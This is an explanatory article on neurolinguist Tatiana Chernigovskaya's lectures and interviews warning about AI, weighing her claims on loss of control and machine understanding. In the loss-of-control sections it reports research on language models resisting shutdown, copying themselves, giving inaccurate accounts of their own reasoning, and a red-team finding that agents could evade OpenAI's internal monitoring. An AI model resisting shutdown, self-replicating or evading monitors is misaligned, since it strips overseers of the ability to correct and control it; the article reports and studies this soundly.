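# Tatiana Chernigovskaya's Lectures and Interviews on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence

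## Who Chernigovskaya is and whom she reaches

Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya (born 7 February 1947 in Leningrad, now St Petersburg) is a Russian neurolinguist, a professor at St Petersburg University and the director of its Institute for Cognitive Studies. She studies how the brain handles language, but she is famous for her television appearances, public lectures and interviews, in which she explains the brain to non-specialists and warns them about artificial intelligence (AI).

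Chernigovskaya makes three main claims in her warnings about AI: people may lose control of it; machines do not understand things as people do, however well they perform; and people who hand their thinking over to machines will get worse at thinking. She rarely presents these claims as a system. She raises them during talks about the brain, which sometimes also include remarks on ants and stories about the Dalai Lama.

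### Training and posts

Chernigovskaya earned her degree in English philology at Leningrad's university, specialising in experimental phonetics, the laboratory study of speech sounds. She then worked among physiologists at the Sechenov Institute of the Academy of Sciences. St Petersburg University's short staff entry, *Chernigovskaya Tatiana*, dates her start there to 1972, and she stayed until 1998. The university's longer Russian record, *Татьяна Владимировна Черниговская*, lists her in the institute's laboratories for bioacoustics, the differences between the two halves of the human brain, and the comparative physiology of the senses.

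Chernigovskaya's first thesis, in 1977, was in physiology and dealt with how people hear slow changes in the loudness of sounds, including speech. Her second, in 1993, was on how language and cognition evolved and earned her the higher Russian doctorate in both linguistics and physiology. She became a professor at St Petersburg University in 1995 and started Russia's first master's programmes in psycholinguistics and in cognitive studies. In 2020, on her initiative, the university turned its Laboratory for Cognitive Studies into a separate institute, according to its *Tatiana Chernigovskaya is a laureate of the OGANESSON Prize* (2025). She has also held a post at the Bekhtereva Institute of the Human Brain, which is listed alongside the university in her 2021 article on brain and meaning, *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе*.

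In June 2019 Chernigovskaya joined the bureau of the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of artificial intelligence and cognitive research. Because the council deals with methodology, her seat shows that the Academy wants her opinion on how to study minds and machines, but it is not evidence that she has built AI systems.

Chernigovskaya's field is neurolinguistics, the study of how the brain produces and understands language. Much of the research examines people whose language is impaired. A stroke, for example, can cause aphasia, a loss of language, and researchers use the pattern of the loss (nouns but not verbs, or endings but not stems) as a clue to how the healthy brain organises words. Other researchers scan people's brains while they listen, or track their eyes while they read.

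Some of this work is closer to AI than the field's name suggests. Linguists have long disagreed about how people produce verb forms. One theory is that the brain has a built-in module that applies a rule to regular verbs ("walk", "walked") and looks up irregular ones ("go", "went") in memory. Another is that a network learns every form from experience, by frequency and resemblance, without using rules. Russian is a good test because its verbs fall into many classes, not just two. Chernigovskaya studied children with language disorders and patients with aphasia, and concluded that the data fitted neither model and that the field needed a third. The Moscow psychologists Sergienko and Aleksandrov summarise the matter this way in *Рецензия на книгу Т.В. Черниговской “Чеширская улыбка кота Шрёдингера”* (2015), a journal review of her book.

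A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a very large learning network of that general family. It is a program trained on a great mass of text to continue and answer text. In training, the program is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over more text than any person could read, and nobody types in the rules of grammar. A further round of training rewards good answers, producing a program that responds to questions.

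Chernigovskaya was thinking about learning networks well before the public had heard of them, and her doubts about thinking machines predate the latest products. The book that Sergienko and Aleksandrov reviewed came out in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, and in it she already held that neither the brain nor language could ever be adequately modelled.

Her record includes no work on building, training or testing AI systems. The university lists thirteen theses that her students defended between 1996 and 2018. They cover hearing words in noise, intonation in schizophrenia, a Russian-Norwegian trade pidgin, pronouns and reading, and none is about AI. When she described possible AI research of her own in *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2024), an interview with the state news agency RIA Novosti, she proposed studying people. She suggested using surveys with carefully designed scales to find out whether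 respondents credit chatbots with consciousness, and eye-tracking to see whether the "face" of an AI holds anyone's attention.

Chernigovskaya's expertise as a neurolinguist supports some of her claims about AI more than others. When she says that machines do not understand, she knows the human side of the comparison as well as anyone in Russia, but the machine side only at second hand. Her claim that relying on AI weakens thinking belongs to the psychology of memory and learning, which is close to her field. Her claim that people could lose control of AI is the furthest from it, because it depends on how engineers train a system and how the system behaves under test. On that subject she relies on other people's results. She may read them well, but her title of professor adds little to the argument, and an audience that came to know her as an authority on the brain could easily overlook this.

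### Where she speaks about AI

Chernigovskaya first reached the public through television. She hosted series on Kultura, the state channel for the arts and learning, including "The Starry Sky of Thought", and presented a slot named "Intellect" in the programme "Night" on the St Petersburg-based Fifth Channel. By 2015 she was familiar enough for Sergienko and Aleksandrov to write that most people knew her from the screen and that readers of her book would probably hear her voice as they read. She has also appeared on the talk programme "Rules of Life", where, according to St Petersburg University, the discussion covered the workings of the brain, the influence of genes on the will, and fear. A later film series, "The Path to the Nature of Mind", opened in 2023, according to the Chinese version of the university's prize announcement, *圣大塔季扬娜·切尔尼戈夫斯卡娅教授荣获 “奥加涅相奖”*. In the first film she asked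 whether music and mathematics would still exist if the human species did not.

None of these descriptions mentions AI. Television seems to have made her the person Russians look to for explanations of the brain, and she already had that standing when she began speaking about AI.

On 10 January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Chernigovskaya gave an online lecture on AI for St Petersburg University's Barcelona office, in Russian with simultaneous interpreting into Spanish. The university's announcement, *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, promised "encyclopaedic knowledge" and charm. In April 2024, she gave a public lecture in Kazan, in which loss of control was a theme, and spoke at the Lomonosov Readings, an annual conference that Moscow State University held that year from 17 to 19 April. The hosts there were economists, and the programme was mostly about Russia's labour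 shortage and its schools. Her report contrasted natural and artificial intelligence, and Scientific Russia's *AI, culture of failure and the brain that creates worlds* treated it as one of the key moments of the opening.

She has also taken the subject abroad in person. In 2023 she attended a conference on animal consciousness in Dharamsala, India, in which the Dalai Lama took part. In 2024 she attended its successor in Kathmandu, which widened the topic to non-human consciousness in general, and so to AI. The RIA Novosti interview followed, and the university put it on its English site on 25 September 2024. Several of her answers in this long interview concern AI, while others cover foie gras, street cats, gene editing and whether a portable scanner could catch a cheating market trader. The same year the television presenter Roman Gerasimov interviewed her for the university's 300th anniversary,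 partly about how modern technology is affecting education.

Chernigovskaya gave the most recent of these talks, "Cognition: who or what?", on 24 August 2026, the first day of the eleventh International Conference on Cognitive Science in Nizhny Novgorod. According to *«Нам бы надо опомниться»* (2026), a report by the regional news agency НИА Нижний Новгород, she discussed the number of people who have ever lived, then octopuses, faked information, children's memory and what AI lacks.

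Chernigovskaya has a way to reach officials as well as the general public. The university lists her as a member of the president's council for science and education and of a council working group on research priorities. There is no record of how often she has raised AI in either body.

### How large the audience is

Sergienko and Aleksandrov write that Chernigovskaya's presence invariably brings a programme high ratings, but they cite no ratings. The university calls her widely known. These accounts give no television audience figures, nor do they give dated view counts for particular AI lectures, which would be the obvious evidence of her reach.

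View counts would need careful handling. YouTube has run slowly in Russia since 2024, which pushes viewers towards domestic sites such as VK Video and Rutube, so a lecture from 2022 and one from 2025 could draw the same audience but show very different YouTube totals. The count on the original video also leaves out people who watch copies or short clips posted by others. A single view can represent someone who watched for two hours or someone who left after a minute.

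The remaining signs are indirect, and prizes are the most visible of them. The Academy of Sciences gave her an honorary diploma for popularising science in 2008 and its gold medal for the same in 2017. In 2016 she won the "For Fidelity to Science" award, which, according to its organisers at За верность науке, goes each year to outstanding work in science communication. She also won the OGANESSON Prize for 2024, for popularising science and for research that joins neurobiology, linguistics and psychology. The nuclear physicist Yuri Oganessian, after whom element 118 is named, set up that prize in 2023 with 20 million roubles he had won. According to JINR's *OGANESSON Prize*, the page of the nuclear research institute in Dubna that runs it, institutes, academicians and heads of creative unions nominate candidates, and a committee of experts under a former president of the Academy decides.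 Her fellow winners included an analytical chemist and the vice-chancellor of a South African university.

A prize of this kind shows that senior scientists approve of her as a public voice for science. It is very weak evidence of how many people listen to her, because the public has no part in awarding it. The honours also began long before she was known for warning about AI, so they cannot count as an endorsement of the warnings.

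Chernigovskaya's book "The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat" first appeared in 2013 with a scholarly press. AST, one of Russia's largest trade publishers, brought out an edition in 2021, and a Bulgarian translation, *Мозък, език и съзнание*, followed in 2022. The book collects articles from almost half a century of work, and she explains in the preface that she chose not to revise them or make their style consistent. The contents include an experiment on how people recognise the calls of capuchin monkeys, a brain-scanning study of how listeners divide up phrases, and a section on the evolution of the kidney. Trade publishers do not usually print such material for its own sake, so the likeliest explanation is that her name sells the book. This is probably the best evidence of her popularity that does not come from an admirer, but it does not show interest in her views on AI. The introduction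 mentions AI as one of several fields that now make up cognitive research.

The evidence suggests that Chernigovskaya has been among the better-known scientists in Russia for more than a decade and has some following in other languages. Nobody has shown how many people have heard her speak about AI in particular, or whether any of them changed their minds.

### What happens to her words on the way

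Many people know Chernigovskaya only from headlines and quotations, not whole talks. These can mislead, even when her own university publishes them. St Petersburg University's *We don't have the faintest idea how reflexivity occurs in the brain* reports a talk she gave to a Russian association for the promotion of science. According to a subheading halfway down, she "explains why artificial intelligence can be dangerous", but the text beneath it is about creativity and mentions neither AI nor danger. She describes one brain network that supports memory and imagination and another that controls goal-directed behaviour, mentions scans of jazz musicians improvising, and recommends reading the letters and drafts of great artists. Anyone who skims the page will wrongly think she warns about AI there.

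The English is also unreliable in places. In the same report, she recalls that textbooks once recognised five to ten types of neuron, then adds that recent estimates put the figure at about 1,000 neurons. She must have meant 1,000 types, since the report puts the brain's total at 85 billion neurons a few lines later. The university's English version of the Moscow conference report contains a stray Russian sentence about a festive leaflet to be sent with utility bills. It seems that nobody checked these translations closely, so any argument that depends on a single English word of hers needs to be checked against the Russian.

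News outlets prefer her sharpest lines for headlines. On 26 August 2026 the Nizhny Novgorod agency published its long account of her lecture and, 21 minutes later, a short one. The short one, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Татьяна Черниговская* (2026), takes its headline from her remark that she knows several people with perfect memories who are "very unintelligent". In the lecture she used this joke to make a point about AI, that a vast store of information is not the same as understanding, but the headline leaves the point out. The RIA Novosti headline reports her as saying that man may stop being the "king of nature". She raised this as a question in an answer about opinion surveys, where she said she wants researchers to ask the public whether we are still kings or "not quite kings anymore".

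Further from the original lectures and interviews, quotations circulate with no mention of the occasion. In September 2026 a general news site ran RuNews24.ru's *«Не общайтесь с придурками»* (2026), "Don't associate with idiots", presented as harsh advice from Professor Chernigovskaya. According to its summary, her appearances regularly go viral and her phrases immediately become quotations. It gives no figures for this, but its headline is an example of a phrase used that way. A quotation without a date or place may be accurate, shortened or someone else's, so it is nearly useless for working out what she thinks about AI.

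### Criticism of her as a populariser

Searches have found no named scientist or journalist who accuses Chernigovskaya of getting the science wrong, although a public figure this prominent, speaking so far beyond her laboratory work, might be expected to have a well-known critic. Such critics may still exist, and the searches would not find complaints that specialists make only in private.

The review by Sergienko and Aleksandrov is the closest thing to a professional assessment, and it is very friendly. They call her honest and devoted to science, and say her long experience with language and the brain obliges readers to take her conclusions on those subjects seriously. Their disagreements are small. She had written that the fashion for dividing the mind into left and right brain was long over. They think this is too optimistic, since psychologists, teachers and journalists still use the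 idea. They would also add selection to her list of principles that govern how both bodies and languages evolve.

Both reviewers are psychologists, and they were judging a book about language and consciousness. Their praise applies to the subjects on which she did her own experiments, not to her forecasts about AI. The press offers little expert assessment of those forecasts either. Neither the Moscow conference report nor the short one from Nizhny Novgorod includes a reply from an AI researcher.

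## Her claim that people may lose control of AI

Chernigovskaya's main statements about losing control of AI come from a public lecture in Kazan in April 2024 and an interview with her university in March 2025. In Kazan she joked about a machine that would disable its own off switch, but in the later interview she said flatly that people will not be able to shut AI down.

### The Kazan lecture and the 2025 interview

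Chernigovskaya gave the Kazan lecture with Alexander Kaplan, a physiologist from Moscow State University. The newspaper Business Online reported it and her university published a short English summary, St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya during a lecture on AI in Kazan* (2024), so her words have passed through a reporter and a translator. She said that mankind had never before faced "a real competitor". She recalled the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, but thought the situation now was different. She wanted people to build AI so that they can tell what it already knows, because these are "self-learning systems". She added that more and more experts say they "are not sure they know what is going on out there", where "out there" probably translates a Russian word that here means inside the machine.

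She then quoted Gogol's *Taras Bulba*, in which an old Cossack tells the son who has betrayed him, "I gave you life, I will also kill you", and shoots him. She said humanity should be able to say the same to AI. But she added what she called a stupid joke, that if she were "GPT 128 C", an imaginary future model, she would first make sure that nobody could switch her off. The university's summary ends with Elon Musk's estimate that the chance of AI killing off humanity is no more than 20%, but Chernigovskaya offers no estimate of her own.

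In St Petersburg University's interview *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems*, published on 19 March 2025, Chernigovskaya was asked whether it is risky to get used to AI's help. She first praised it for routine work. No doctor can examine thousands of X-rays, she said, so a machine that can is welcome. Then she said that AI could become very dangerous, because it already outperforms people at many tasks and will keep improving. Some of her colleagues call this alarmist, arguing that people created AI and can turn it off. She replied that these colleagues are ignorant of the situation and that only naive people are not worried. "We will not be able to shut AI down", she said, without explaining why.

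Leonid Ashkinazi, a physicist who teaches at a Moscow school and edits a popular science magazine, argues against the fear of AI in his essay *Искусственный – это естественно, или против артифобии* (2025). His rule of thumb is that words like "impossible" and "never" show only that the writer is frightened and wants company. He was not writing about Chernigovskaya, and frightened people are sometimes right. Still, a prediction as confident as hers needs a reason beyond its strong wording.

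### The argument in order

Put together, the lecture and the interview contain an argument that she never sets out step by step:

1. AI already beats people at many tasks and keeps improving.
2. Its builders do not understand what it has learned.
3. A capable system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off.
4. So people may be unable to stop it.

She supports the claim about capability with examples and the claim about the builders by citing unnamed experts. She bases the claim about shutdown on a joke. In the interview, she concludes that people will lose control of AI, rather than that they may.

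Her most personal example of what AI can do involves DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The rector of a Moscow university asked it who Chernigovskaya was, and within minutes it produced a detailed account of her teachers, her early work and how her interests had changed. She was shocked, and said she would struggle to write anything so thorough about a colleague. She does not say whether she checked the account for mistakes, and a professor who has given many interviews is an easy subject for a program trained on public text.

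Stronger evidence came in September 2026, when the American company OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, as Svetlana Prokopyeva recounts in *ИИ говорит "нет"* (2026), a column for Radio Svoboda. Given suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. This ability bears on control more directly than reading X-rays does, because people restrain AI systems largely with other computer systems, such as passwords, access limits and monitoring software. But skill alone does not make a system uncontrollable. People can still shut down chess programs, which have beaten every human champion for decades.

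### What the builders can and cannot see

"Self-learning systems" is a misleading description of most AI products. A model's internal numbers change during training, but the company then usually freezes them and gives every user the same model. The model may search the web or keep notes that affect what it does next time, but its numbers stay the same until the company trains it again. This makes the model easier to control, because testers can put it through the same situation many times before it changes.

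The fixed model is still opaque, meaning that its builders cannot fully explain what it has learned or why it gives an answer. Nobody wrote its numbers by hand, and you can learn almost nothing from a single one. Even the science writer Denis Tulinov, who dismisses the idea of language models enslaving humanity, says in T-Invariant's *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot* that everyone agrees they are opaque and that nobody clearly understands how they reach their conclusions.

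Researchers can now read parts of a model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable stand-in for the model's inner workings and traced which internal features led to an answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This change is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer.

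The same researchers found that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. The model they studied added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school. Their method for studying the model gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

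Companies also monitor what their models do, which is easier than interpreting their internal workings but has gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR in October 2026, describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could avoid being monitored. So the experts Chernigovskaya mentioned in Kazan were right to be unsure that they knew what was going on, and they still would be.

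Alexander Kugaevskikh, an associate professor of software engineering at ITMO University in St Petersburg, told the broadcaster RT that the fears of leading developers have no serious basis. According to Lenta.ru's *В России оценили риски утраты контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he argued that even if a network's logic becomes too complex for people to follow, that will not mean they have lost control of its behaviour. He has a point, since a rider can control a horse without knowing anything about its brain, but riders can draw on thousands of years of experience with horses. People who cannot follow a new model's logic know only how it behaved in the situations they tested. Its complexity therefore does not show that they will lose control, but it makes it harder for them to know whether they have it.

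### Why a system might resist shutdown

The joke about GPT 128 C has a serious argument behind it, which Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence* (2014). A program whose only goal is to win at chess can't win any more games once someone switches it off. If it can plan ahead and has information about the switch, it therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The same is true of a program whose goal is to cure a disease or make paper clips. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays on, so a system can try to stay on even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

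Some familiar replies do not address Omohundro's argument. Ashkinazi argues that people want to live because evolution removed those who did not, and that they wrongly project their own vices onto machines with no such history. This is a reason to doubt that a machine would be spiteful, but the chess program example does not depend on spite or evolution. Kugaevskikh makes a different objection in RuNews24.ru's *Галлюцинируют и не ставят цели* ("They hallucinate and do not set goals", 2026), but Omohundro's argument applies just as well to a system that pursues a goal somebody gave it.

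The argument assumes a system that pursues its goal consistently and plans far enough ahead to see the switch as an obstacle. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models are like this. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests, while others did not. Her joke is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, although the tests did not show that a model could stop engineers who can cut the power.

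### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, shows why resistance is not inevitable, however. The paper presents a mathematical model of a machine and a person who can turn it off. The machine's goal is to do whatever is good for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

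Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the person, and only the person, not the machine, knows which.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | +5 |

Letting the person decide is best, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Keeping the off switch available serves the machine's own goal, because a person reaching for the switch gives it new information.

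The result depends on several assumptions. One is that the machine is unsure whether the action is good, because if it is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking. Another is that the person judges well. Suppose the machine puts the chance that the action is good at 90%, so that acting at once is worth +7 on average. Asking a person who never makes mistakes is worth +9, but asking one who makes the wrong choice one time in five is worth only +6.8, so in that case the machine does slightly better by not asking.

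The most demanding assumption is that the machine's goal is to do what the person wants. A program whose only goal is to win at chess has no reason to stop just because its owner would like it to. Companies train their models to be helpful, but the models' inner workings are so hard to interpret that the companies cannot confirm they have produced the machine in the game. Hadfield-Menell et al. give Chernigovskaya's colleagues a better argument than "we created it", because they describe a machine with a reason to let people switch it off, though nobody has yet shown how to build one reliably.

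### What "shut AI down" could mean

Even a system with a reason to resist being turned off needs a way to do it, and Chernigovskaya names none. It might copy itself to other computers, or persuade the people in charge to leave it running. Her sentence is easier to defend if "AI" means the whole technology and not a single program that resists. Just after it, she says that medicine, space research and other fields will go on using AI tools, and a hospital that depends on such a tool cannot casually turn it off. Nobody can now recall every copy of DeepSeek, the model that startled her, because its makers published it for anyone to download.

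Several Russian-speaking commentators agree that nobody can stop AI in this broader sense, although they are much less worried than she is. In March 2023, Musk and more than a thousand others signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. T-Invariant's *Letter from Billionaires* (2023) collected reactions to it. The mathematician Elena Bunina thought a freeze would only drive development underground, where people would use it to do harm. Anton Kuznetsov, a philosopher at Moscow State University, said no power could halt the research, and he saw the letter as a bid for attention and influence. Vladimir Gubailovsky, who has written a book on AI and the brain, also thought the research could not be stopped, no matter who signed the letter.

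They were talking about halting research, which is a matter of competition between companies and states. Her joke in Kazan was about a machine defending itself. Someone could believe that nobody can halt the industry and still expect any particular system to turn off when asked. Chernigovskaya does not say whether she means that people cannot halt the industry or that they cannot turn off a machine, and evidence for the first claim does little to support the second.

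### Writers who think the danger lies elsewhere

Some of what these writers say applies to Chernigovskaya's claim, though none of them was responding to her. The reactions in T-Invariant were published a year before the Kazan lecture, Kugaevskikh was replying to developers, and the others address the fear of AI in general.

The researcher Aleksandr Khomyakov comes closest to offering a rival account of the danger. At a seminar described in HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*, he joked about a machine uprising and said that the real threat comes from people who use AI badly. One of his examples was a doctor who trusts a program's mistaken reading of an X-ray, though Chernigovskaya welcomes the use of AI to read X-rays. Another was driverless cars that crashed because their training had not included ambulances, overturned vans or parked fire engines.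 He also said that AI is at most 95% accurate, but no single figure could hold for every program and task.

Khomyakov is right to call the dangers he describes nearer, because they don't require an intelligent machine and some had already happened. But they don't rule out the loss of control that Chernigovskaya warns about. He also expects that a system with a model of itself could one day refuse instructions, and he wants preventive measures in place before then. People can work on both kinds of danger at once, since a hospital can check its X-ray software while others work on how to switch off an AI system.

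Other reassurances are now out of date. In *Боязнь искусственного интеллекта* (2024), written for the Russian technology site Teplitsa, Kira Fedorova reviewed the arguments and said that ChatGPT could not make decisions and remained under human control. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot that waits for the next question, but it does not fit a model like Astra, which can search for security flaws on its own. The historian Vardan Bagdasaryan makes a similar claim without tying it to any product. In *Опасная метафора* (2026), an interview with the political weekly Zavtra, he says that "artificial intelligence" is only a metaphor, that technology is a tool, and that the real trouble is the decline of human beings.

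Chernigovskaya would accept part of this, since she also denies that machines understand. In August 2026, the Nizhny Novgorod agency reported her view that AI has no real picture of the world but can behave as though it had one. Behaviour is what matters for control, because a system that blocks its own shutdown causes the same problem whether or not it understands what it is doing.

Ashkinazi is optimistic for another reason. He expects programs to gradually become able to resist people, as children do with their parents, which would leave time to adapt. The only real danger he sees is that a program busy with its own affairs will stop serving its user. He then admits that machine intelligence might at some point start to develop quickly. In that case, he jokes, there is hope because people protect other species and create nature reserves, especially if the reserve has internet. He thus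 concedes most of what Chernigovskaya fears.

### Her proposals for keeping control

Chernigovskaya does not want people to give up AI. In the 2025 interview she says they must settle "who is the master in the house", and that people assign the tasks and AI must not do whatever it wants. She quotes "Shadow, know your place", a line from Evgeny Schwartz's play about a scholar whose shadow breaks free and becomes king. She supports calls for worldwide systems to prevent a loss of control, and says that designing them is work for the most talented minds, beyond even straight-A students. She does not say what the safeguards would contain or who would enforce them. Her support for them also seems to conflict with her claim that people will not be able to shut AI down, unless she means that this will happen only if nobody acts.

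By late 2026 companies and governments had taken some steps to keep AI under human control, most of them voluntary. Microsoft had drafted a code requiring its models to accept shutdown but had not yet used it in training, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

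The worldwide part of her proposal had made the least progress. In November the UN Secretary-General was still asking countries to agree on a global framework within a year. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign it, though Chernigovskaya had named them, along with Russia, as the main countries developing AI.

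## Her claim that machines do not understand

Chernigovskaya accepts that machines can beat people at chess and Go, but she denies that they understand what they are doing. She bases this on her view of the brain.

### The brain as a semiotic space

Chernigovskaya thinks the brain's main job is to produce meanings, although people often describe it as a device that takes in and processes information. "Our brain is a semiotic space", she told the Russian Association for the Promotion of Science, in the talk that St Petersburg University reported. She meant that the brain creates information more than it collects it. Semiotics is the study of signs, which are things that stand for something else, such as words or gestures. Her example in Nizhny Novgorod was a pair of glasses, and the Nizhny Novgorod agency quotes her as saying that people could just as well have called it an apple.

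In her 2021 article, *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе*, she argues that meanings matter more than algorithms or syntax (the rules for combining words). A small child learning to talk takes in a huge amount of information every day, most of it about what words mean. She cites Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi, who estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, of which about 12 million concern word meanings and fewer than a thousand concern syntax. She adds that meaning arises between the person who produces a sign and the person who reads it, rather than in either brain alone, and that the exchange works only if they share enough culture.

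This describes people well, but it doesn't show that a machine could never do the same. Mollica and Piantadosi measured word meaning in bits, and their total would almost fit on a floppy disk. Her own main example from AI also suggests that a machine could. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat the champion program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. She wrote that the "semantic gap" between intuition and logic had been overcome. She later used "semantic gap" to mean the difference between handling symbols and grasping what they mean, and she says that gap remains open.

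### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

For a reason why no machine could ever cross the gap, Chernigovskaya turned in the same talk to Roger Penrose, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. As she summarised him, some of what the brain does is not computation, so better computers will not help. She did not give his argument, which he set out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It relies on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could use to generate proofs. Simplified, it goes like this:

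1. Suppose a formal system F captures everything that a mathematician can recognise as true.
2. Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, which makes G true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. So she can recognise a truth that F cannot prove, and F did not capture everything after all.

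The same reasoning works for any F, so Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation.

The standard objection is to step 4. The mathematician can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be all of her mathematical reasoning, and people do not know that their own reasoning is free of contradiction. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Penrose has replied to it at length but has persuaded few logicians.

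He also proposes that quantum processes in the brain do what computation cannot, which no experiment has shown. Chernigovskaya now seems to treat this as an open question. In *Мозг и его «Я»* ("The Brain and Its 'I'", 2026), her book with the neurophysiologist Konstantin Anokhin, she asks how much quantum laws matter to how the brain works, according to Svetlana Yastrebova's review *What is my mind?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026).

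Recent AI proofs do not refute Penrose. A program that writes a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, works within a formal system, which his argument allows. But nearly everything human mathematicians publish would also fit within such a system, so even if he is right, his argument rules out very little of ordinary mathematics for machines.

### What AI lacked in 2024

Chernigovskaya gave her fullest list of what machines lack at "Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness", a conference at the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. It ran from 23 to 25 October 2024, according to MGIMO AI Centre's *International Interdisciplinary Conference ‘Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence’*. RIA Novosti reported her as saying that the semantic gap between artificial and natural intelligence had not yet been bridged, "but the key word is 'yet'". This was a large concession, because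 she had held in her 2013 book that nobody could ever adequately model the brain or language.

Two years later, parts of the list are out of date. She said that artificial systems could not reproduce themselves, but in December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported, in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, that two openly available models had copied themselves when given suitable tools and told to try. One started a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. Copying a file is much easier than biological reproduction, but it is enough to reproduce a program.

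She also said that these systems had no society of their own and did not communicate with each other "beyond our will". They now communicate a great deal. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under a single researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Her qualification still holds here, because a person chose the goal and set up the team. The agents probably did not form a society either, since they had no life together outside their work.

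Chernigovskaya's argument that machines lack a body is harder to judge. Some AI systems do have bodies, at least part of the time. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a real humanoid that picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. But her point was that human thinking involves the body, and a robot controlled by a model that learned mostly from text has not grown up needing food or avoiding pain. That part of her claim stands, though she doesn't show that understanding requires such a history.

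Chernigovskaya has support on common sense from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of five researchers whose views appear in SecurityLab's *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026). Mitchell imagines a chatbot that explains how to fix a dishwasher and tells the owner to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one to press. Mitchell doubts that the chatbot could reliably apply its own advice like this. Many models now accept photographs, so researchers can test this, and a score of 61 out of 100 on simple robot tasks suggests that Mitchell is still partly right.

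Chernigovskaya's most technical claim was that people think with syntax, semantics and pragmatics, while AI thinks "only syntactically". Semantics is what words mean, and pragmatics is what people use them to do. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about someone's ability, but at dinner it is a request. Chatbots handle such sentences easily, so the claim is wrong about their behaviour. It could still be right about what happens inside them, which researchers have begun to study.

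### Whether models have a picture of the world

In her August 2026 lecture, Chernigovskaya said that a model has no real picture of the world but can act as though it had one because it is well trained. According to the Nizhny Novgorod agency's shorter report, this lack becomes apparent when a system has to transfer knowledge from one field to another or relate it to the physical world.

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small version of this question in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, which it might have done by picking up surface patterns. But the researchers found that they could read the state of each square from the network's internal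 activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network began to predict moves that were legal in that position, so it was evidently using something like an internal board. The Anthropic researchers who changed a large language model's answer by replacing its features for Texas with those for California found similar evidence.

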